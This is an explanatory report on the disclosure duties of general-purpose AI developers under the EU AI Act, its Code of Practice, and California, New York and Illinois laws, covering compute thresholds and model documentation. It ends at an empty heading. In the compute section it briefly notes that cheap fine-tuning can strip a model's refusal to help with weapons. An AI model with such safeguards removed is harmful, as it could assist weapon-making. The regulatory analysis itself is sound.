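# Reporting and Transparency Obligations for Developers of General-Purpose AI

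## What developers disclose, to whom, and under which rules

Developers of general-purpose AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a growing set of reporting duties. They must describe how they made a model and what it can do, how they check it for severe dangers, and what happened when something went wrong. Some of this information goes on a public website, some to a regulator in confidence, and some only to businesses that build products on the model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a broad set of these duties. California has had its own law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. There are also voluntary arrangements, namely a code of conduct and accompanying questionnaire from the G7 group of large economies, and the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023.

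### A law firm's chatbot

Suppose a law firm in Lyon wants a chatbot that answers clients' questions about tenancy law. The firm can't afford to train a language model from scratch, so it pays an AI company for access to an existing one. It adds a chat window, its own documents and some instructions, and puts the chatbot on its website under the firm's name.

The AI company supplies a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, describes this as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. For example, the same model can explain tenancy law, write software and translate a recipe. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The chatbot that clients talk to is an "AI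 system", which the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act describe as a model with further parts added, such as a user interface.

The AI company is the model's provider because it developed the model, or had someone develop it, and placed it on the EU market under its own name. It is a provider even if it offers the model for free or has its headquarters in San Francisco. The law firm is also a provider, but of an AI system, and because its system runs on a model, the Act calls it a downstream provider. The Act's wording also covers a company that builds a chatbot on its own model, but the term matters most when two companies are involved, because the downstream provider then needs information that the model's provider has. If the firm had bought a finished chatbot for its lawyers to use, it would be a "deployer", and the model's developer would not have to give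 it the model documentation that downstream providers receive.

The Act places extra duties on providers of models that carry systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It identifies these models mainly by the amount of computing power used to train them.

### Three questions to ask of a disclosure

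It helps to ask what a disclosure describes, who reads it, and what compels the company to make it.

A disclosure can describe a model, including its training, abilities and test results. It can describe an organisation's procedures, such as how dangerous a model must be for the company to hold back its release, and who makes that decision. Or it can describe an event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the files that hold what the model learned in training) or a death that an AI system helped to cause. The distinction matters because a reader cannot tell from a written procedure alone whether the company follows it.

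What a developer discloses about the same subject can depend on who receives it. For the training data of the model behind the law firm's chatbot, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can request a technical file covering the training, testing and validation data. The law firm receives documentation on the type of data, where it came from and how the developer selected it. A novelist who suspects that her books were in the training set gets only the summary of training content that every provider must publish. The AI Office cannot show her the technical file, because the Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets.

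Laws are the clearest way to compel disclosure. A company's own promise is the least binding, because the company can change it at any time unless a law prevents that. A voluntary questionnaire is similar, since no company has to complete it, though all that do answer the same questions.

A company may sign a code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind the company whether it signs or not, so the company is only choosing how to prove its compliance. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

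### The instruments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires all providers to keep a technical file for the authorities, document the model for companies that want to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish the summary of training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, guard against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical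 infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models already apply, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers in the EU. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems (in recruitment or credit scoring, for example), to December 2027 and August 2028.

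Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters are open to every provider, while its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. A signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form. If its model carries systemic risk, it also writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks before release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security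 chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, launched an accompanying reporting framework, a common questionnaire in which organisations describe how their practices compare with the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* mentions an analysis of submissions from 20 organisations. In March 2026 the OECD announced a streamlined version 2.0 of the framework.

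Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. They state how a developer assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at given levels of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both published one in 2023. Frameworks are still company policy, but laws now require the largest developers to have one. Developers also publish system cards, which report on the tests and safeguards for a particular model at its release.

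California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most compute-intensive models must publish a safety framework and, before they release a new model, a transparency report on it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

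New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and on 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register before the law takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new office called DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the scheme. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, but it also requires independent audits of developers' compliance, which neither California nor New York does, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

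| Instrument | What the disclosure describes | Who reads it | What compels it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties of all providers | The model | AI Office, on request; downstream providers; the public (training-content summary only) | Law | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, incident reports on models with systemic risk | Events | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Law | As above |
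| Code of Practice | The model, procedures and events | Mainly the AI Office and downstream providers | A code that providers may sign to show compliance with the AI Act | 21 full signatories; xAI for one chapter |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Procedures | The public | Voluntary questionnaire | Open since February 2025 |
| Company safety frameworks and system cards | Procedures (frameworks); the model (system cards) | The public | The company's own promise, unless a law requires the document | In use since 2023 |
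| California, SB 53 | Procedures, the model and events | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use risks | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Procedures, the model and events | The public; DIGIT for incidents and internal-use risks | Law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California, plus independent audits | Much as in California | Law | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

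The table lists the safety framework under several kinds of obligation, and who gets to read it depends on which one applies. California requires companies to publish it on their websites. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the full, unredacted text, while the public may get a summary, but only where publication would help reduce risk.

### What disclosure is for

The law firm has reason to want disclosure because it answers to its clients for the chatbot's mistakes but cannot look inside the model. Article 53 therefore requires documentation that gives companies in its position "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and lets them meet their own duties under the Act.

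Developers train these models on vast amounts of data that may include copyrighted works, such as novels. The Commission gives this as the reason for requiring both a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These are meant to help rightsholders discover uses of their work and act on them. How well this works depends on how much the summary reveals, and the Act requires only that it be "sufficiently detailed". Signatories of the Code must also name a contact point for complaints.

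Regulators want to learn about dangers early. Developers send a Model Report to the AI Office before they place the model on the market, and California's summaries of internal use can alert officials to a risk from a model that no customer has used. Incident reports come after the event, but they can still inform officials before another one occurs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

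Journalists, researchers and competitors can use a published framework to check whether a company does what it said it would. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company followed its procedure on a given day, but California law helps by penalizing materially false statements about compliance and protecting certain employees who speak up.

These aims conflict. A company will probably tell a regulator in confidence things that it would never publish, which helps with early warning but is of no use to journalists. Requiring all disclosures to be public would help journalists but weaken early warning, because companies would probably disclose less. The purpose a disclosure duty can serve therefore depends heavily on who receives the information.

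All of the aims are also weakened because the company under scrutiny writes the documents. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the Act for resting its most demanding obligations on providers' self-declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Its signatories, who include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, campaign for strict enforcement, but the text of the Act supports them on this point, since Article 53 has the provider draw up every document itself. Illinois is attempting an outside check through audits, and New York through a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

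### A different duty: labelling AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act contains a second set of transparency rules, which are easily confused with the duties above. They cover what AI systems produce and how they interact with people. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious. Generated text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it.

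In the Lyon example, these duties fall largely on the law firm. As provider of the chatbot, it must ensure that clients know they are talking to AI. If it publishes an AI-written article on a new housing law, a matter of public interest, it must also label the article, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and the firm takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. These disclosures do not cover how the developer trained the model.

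The names invite the mix-up. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter called "Transparency". Article 50 has its own voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drafted both, and the Commission and the AI Board have approved both. The dates overlap as well: Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the very day on which the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. (Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.)

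But the labelling code addresses a much wider group. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section for providers of generative AI systems and another for the businesses that use them, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) covers both regimes and reports that over 180 organisations had signed the labelling code. This figure could be mistaken for the number of AI developers who have agreed to document their models for the AI Office, which is 21.

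## Which developers and models are covered

Whether a developer owes these disclosures depends mostly on how much arithmetic its computers performed while training the model. Lawmakers in Brussels and in the American states settled on this quantity, called training compute, because it is far easier to count operations than to measure how versatile or dangerous a model is. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU draws one line at 10²³ FLOP and another at 10²⁵, and California draws its line at 10²⁶. (Each step up in the raised number means ten times as much computing, so California's line is a thousand times higher than the EU's first one.)

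### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from tokens, which are fragments of text about as long as a short word. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction. That takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So, approximately:

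training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the training compute of large "dense" models, which use all of their parameters on every token, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same number of tokens comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

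Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and assumes that training reaches half of it. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about 94 days to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

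| Model (all generate text) | Training compute | General-purpose model in the EU (above 10²³) | Presumed systemic risk in the EU (above 10²⁵) | Frontier model in California (above 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| A very large run | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the full duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |

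The formula covers only the training itself, but for the 10²⁵ threshold the European Commission wants developers to count, as a rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has another model generate training text and keeps that text private, the compute for generating it counts, even for text the developer discards. Tests of the finished model don't count, nor do failed experiments that only added to the staff's knowledge.

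Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens, and included the best tenth in its training data. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings the smaller model's total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the systemic-risk rules apply to it.

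### The EU's lower line

The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for general-purpose models, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, a size that the Act's preamble associates with "significant generality". The threshold in the consultation draft was 10²² FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised it because academic groups and non-profits had built the smaller models among its examples purely for research.

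The threshold is still low. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The threshold is also only indicative. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither is one that only composes songs or sharpens photographs. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't binding (only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act), but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer would need a good reason to ignore them.

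### The systemic-risk line, and how to contest it

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets the upper threshold. A model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

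Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the compute threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Developers have to book computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have to send its notice at about the time it finalized its training plan, possibly months before release. The notice states the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

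Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ may have slightly exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold.

A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, doesn't carry systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, including test results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. It can't rely on good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of the provider's duty to reduce it. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end on the day it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

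Which models count as "most advanced" changes as the field advances, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model, which is at 3.6 times the threshold, therefore has a conceivable case if rival models are now much more advanced. That case would be much harder to make for a model at 2 × 10²⁶, twenty times the threshold.

Neither EU compute threshold changed in the first seven months of 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 from 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus's amendments, keeps the upper threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days later, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the indicative lower threshold.

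### The American states

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. Smaller developers of frontier models have fewer duties.

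New York's final text uses the same two figures. Illinois's law, SB 315, follows California's scheme, so it probably covers much the same companies.

The state laws and the AI Act can therefore treat the same company differently. A start-up with little revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is exempt from California's framework requirement but has every systemic-risk duty in the EU, which has no revenue test. A large corporation whose largest model was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission but has no obligations under California's SB 53.

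### Building on someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

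Few developers who modify a model will use a third of its original training compute. If the law firm in Lyon fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of tenancy cases, which would be a very large collection, it would use 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five thousand times as much. To reach that, the firm would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion tokens.

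If the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this fallback threshold is about a sixtieth of the ordinary one, so a company planning serious changes has good reason to ask the original developer for the compute figure.

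A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third test can miss important changes that use little compute. For example, fine-tuning that removes a model's refusal to help with weapons could change its risk substantially with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission's general principle covers this case because it mentions systemic risk, but the change would fall below the one-third threshold that the Commission uses as a guide. The Commission calls the test "primarily forward-looking" and accepts that few modifications may meet it at present.

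### Open-source release

A developer that releases a model as free and open source doesn't have to prepare the technical file or the downstream documentation, and if it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-content summary because, as the European Commission points out, releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it.

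Released openly, the 70-billion-parameter model would qualify for the exemption, and the 400-billion-parameter model, with its presumed systemic risk, would not.

A model counts as "open" here only if anyone is free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies to negotiate separate terms once they pass a certain number of users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

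The developer may not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this rule broadly. Offering the model only on the developer's own website and showing advertisements there counts as charging. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access generally does too, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. The developer may still sell optional support.

### Older models

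Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but how much this helps them depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's life and counts everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. A 2026 update to a 2024 model would therefore seem to keep the 2027 deadline, while a successor with its own main training run would have to comply from the day it reached the market.

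Providers of older models don't have to retrain them to undo past actions if doing so would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. They also get some leniency where information about the training data no longer exists, but they must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training-content summary.

### Models that never leave the company

Models used only for research or prototyping are outside the Act until they reach the market. (Whether the Act covers a model still in testing is a harder matter, which incident reporting brings to a head.)

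A company can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone. The European Commission includes models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own large model and used it to decide on loans would be covered, even if no customer used the model directly. An AI company that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research has a much better argument that it is outside the Act. If the model also writes and maintains the software behind the company's public chatbot, it is unclear whether that process is "essential", and the Commission's guidelines contain no example that settles the question.

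California's law avoids most of this difficulty because it applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, whether or not they release it. It can therefore require developers to summarize the risks from using their models internally.

### Developers outside the EU

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market.

A developer can become a provider without selling anything in Europe. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to a software company in Montreal, which builds a chatbot on it and sells the chatbot in France. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the American developer to be its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly excluding use in the EU. If the Montreal company still sells the chatbot in France, it becomes the model's provider, even though it didn't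 make the model and may know little about it.

If a developer uploads a model to someone else's website, the developer, not the site, is the provider and remains responsible for the model. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the project.

### Is compute the right yardstick?

The main argument for using training compute to decide which models are covered is that it roughly tracks risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) bases this argument on scaling laws, the observed relationship between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring broader abilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objectives.

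Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer knows the figure before the model exists, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

The alternatives to compute also have problems. Mason Hayes & Curran report that when the AI Office drafted the guidelines, it judged benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, "too immature" to classify models reliably. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect stand-in for now and prefers it to the amount of training data, because data quality matters more than volume. But it also asks for an optional route based on capabilities.

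A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. As chips improve and budgets grow, more developers exceed it, including some far behind the leaders. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a model that would once have exceeded the threshold can now stay below it.

European governments have mostly worried that too many models will cross the threshold. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months and the Commission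 had still not committed to a change.

The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes 10²⁵ as an "initial threshold", to be adjusted for better algorithms and hardware and supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission can do both without a new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. That order is questionable, because raising the threshold would relieve developers behind the frontier but do nothing about capable models that need little compute.

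An efficient model below the threshold usually isn't among the most advanced, so it can fairly be said to lack "high-impact capabilities" as the Act defines them. It may still be dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another model gets better at it.

A more specific problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model acquires abilities that would have cost much more to develop from scratch. The European Commission lets developers leave the compute that trained the large model out of the small model's total. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generates a trillion tokens to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating the tokens adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 8.3 × 10²⁴. The small model remains below the threshold, even though the large model's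 training compute was twenty times the threshold.

The guidelines partly answer this. They mention distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and another, and they treat whatever a provider develops from its main training run as the same model. A company that distils its own systemic-risk model might therefore have the same duties for the small version as for the large one. This reading wouldn't cover a competitor that trained its model on the large one's answers.

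The third objection is that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when they work longer. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much compute on the question, but its training compute is still 6.3 × 10²⁴. The EU's count includes the training that teaches a model to reason this way, but neither the EU's count nor California's includes the reasoning itself.

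In the EU, the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's definition doesn't allow this. But the EU's two-week notice requirement also depends on compute, so the provider of an unusually capable model below the threshold has no duty to tell the Commission that it exists. The Commission or its scientific panel would have to find out some other way.

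## Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model

Article 53(1) of the AI Act sets out two documentation duties. Point (a) requires a technical file for the authorities, and point (b) requires information for companies that build on the model. An annex lists the minimum contents for each. (Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both points.)

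Annex XI lists what the technical file for the authorities contains. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the file starts with a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. It then covers the design choices, training process, origin and handling of the data, computing resources and energy consumption. Models with systemic risk also need documentation of their evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which the Code covers in its safety and security chapter.

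Downstream providers get less information than regulators. The European Commission's *Annex XII* repeats most of the general description and adds what they need to build on the model, such as how it interacts with other software and how long an input can be. It covers the type and provenance of the data and how it was curated, but leaves out the training process, compute and energy use.

### The Model Documentation Form

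*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) merges the two annexes into a single Model Documentation Form. (Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the working group on the Code's transparency chapter.) Signatories must record all the information the form requires but may use a different layout. Crosses beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers their information without being asked, while the authorities receive theirs only on request.

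| Part of the form | For authorities and downstream providers | For authorities only | For downstream providers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name; model name and versions; release dates; any earlier model it modifies | Proof that the model is authentic | – |
| Model properties | General architecture; types of input and output; number of parameters (exact only for the AI Office) | Design specifications and the reasons for them | – |
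| Distribution and licences | – | Channels used in the EU; link to the licence | Channels open to downstream providers; type of licence |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | – | Technical means of integration; required hardware and software |
| Training process | – | Stages and methods; reasons for key choices | – |
| Data | Types; provenance; curation | How the developer obtained and selected the data; amount; scope; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | – |
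| Computing resources | – | Training time; training compute; how the developer measured it | – |
| Energy | – | Energy used in training; compute used for a sample task; how the developer measured both | – |

Two items go to the AI Office and downstream providers but not to national authorities: the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and a list of anything else the developer makes available with the model, such as training code.

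In the fields on use, the developer can describe either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts, and can list either the systems that suit the model or those that don't. A downstream provider might therefore receive a long list of intended uses and nothing on where the model works badly.

The developer reports data provenance by ticking boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, or other sources. A downstream provider who sees "user data" ticked learns that the developer trained on material from users, but not how much. The authorities can also obtain descriptions of how the developer acquired the rights to third-party data and how it looked for illegal content or unlawfully processed personal data.

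The recommended length of these descriptions is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the stages of training, so an official who wants to understand an unusual training method will probably have to ask for more detail.

The form also gives some readers less precise numbers than others. Take the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and suppose the developer trained it on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, which would take about 74 days. The entries would look like this:

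| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | – |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | – |
| Training time | 70 days; 100,000 H100 days | 1–3 months | – |

The developer reports training energy in megawatt-hours. For the finished model, it reports the compute needed for a sample task, because the energy used depends on whose hardware runs the model. Generating 100,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, would take roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer that rents its chips and can't get the data to estimate its training energy may write "N/A" if it explains what is missing. Article 53 allows the Commission to prescribe common methods for measuring compute and energy. Without them, each developer describes its own method,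 and two companies' figures may not be comparable.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical file to include the model's evaluation results, but the form has no field for them. The safety and security chapter covers them for models with systemic risk. For any other model, the AI Office could learn from a complete form how much electricity the training used but not how well the model performs, and it would have to request the evaluation results separately.

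### Updates, old versions and deadlines

The documentation must be ready when the model goes on the market. Signatories update it when relevant facts change, including when they release a new version of the same model. They keep the earlier documentation until 10 years after the model's market launch. If a developer launches a model in March 2026 and updates it in 2029, it must keep the original documentation until March 2036. Signatories must also protect the records against unintended alteration.

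Signatories publish contact details for requests. The AI Office states the legal basis and purpose of each request, sets the deadline, and may ask only for items from the form that are strictly necessary for its task at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically when they are checking a high-risk product whose maker didn't develop the underlying model.

Downstream providers can ask for information that is not in the form. The developer must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request, except in exceptional circumstances.

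The Act doesn't contain the 14-day limit or the 10-year rule for these documents. Meta hasn't signed the Code, and xAI hasn't signed its transparency chapter. A company that builds on one of their closed models can therefore rely on Annex XII, but not on getting an answer within 14 days.

### A medical-advice assistant

Suppose a company in Porto wants to sell an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them whether to see a doctor. It builds the assistant on a closed model, so it sends text to the developer's servers and receives replies but never has the model's weights. The developer has signed the Code.

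The company should first read the acceptable use policy, which might forbid medical advice altogether. It can check the maximum input size to see whether a patient's whole medical history will fit. It also learns which kinds of data the developer used and how the developer cleaned them.

A company that builds on the model doesn't learn from the form how often the model recommends a wrong dose, or whether it is worse in Portuguese than in English. The form has no field for test results, and only the authorities see the field on the scope of the data, where a developer would mention healthcare and the languages covered.

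The company can still ask for more information. Under the Code, the developer must supply what the company needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product and to comply with the Act. A request for known error rates on medical questions in Portuguese seems to qualify, but the developer may never have measured them. Since the rule concerns information, the company probably can't make the developer run new tests and would have to run its own.

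The company has no right under these rules to the model's weights or training data, and the form reserves the details of the training process, compute and energy use for the authorities. Its right to the exact number of parameters is less clear. Annex XII includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the minimum that downstream providers must receive, but the form gives them only a range. The developer could argue that the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate. The company could reply that, according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the company has little reason to dispute the point, because it would learn little about wrong doses from an exact parameter count.

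The developer might refuse to give the error rates because they are a trade secret. Article 53(1)(b) may allow this, since it applies "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets. The company could then ask for something less revealing, such as the overall error rate without the test questions. If the developer still refuses, the company can complain to the Commission, test the model more thoroughly itself or choose another supplier. The company must still meet its own obligations for the assistant.

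If the assistant counts as high-risk, which is quite possible for medical software, a national authority checking it can request the missing information through the AI Office. The authority must keep any trade secrets confidential, so it might know more about the model's weaknesses than the company selling the assistant.

The developer must revise its documentation when the model changes, but the transparency chapter sets no advance notice period for customers. A company that needs the model to stay the same during a clinical trial should therefore have this guaranteed in its contract.

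### The dispute over trade secrets

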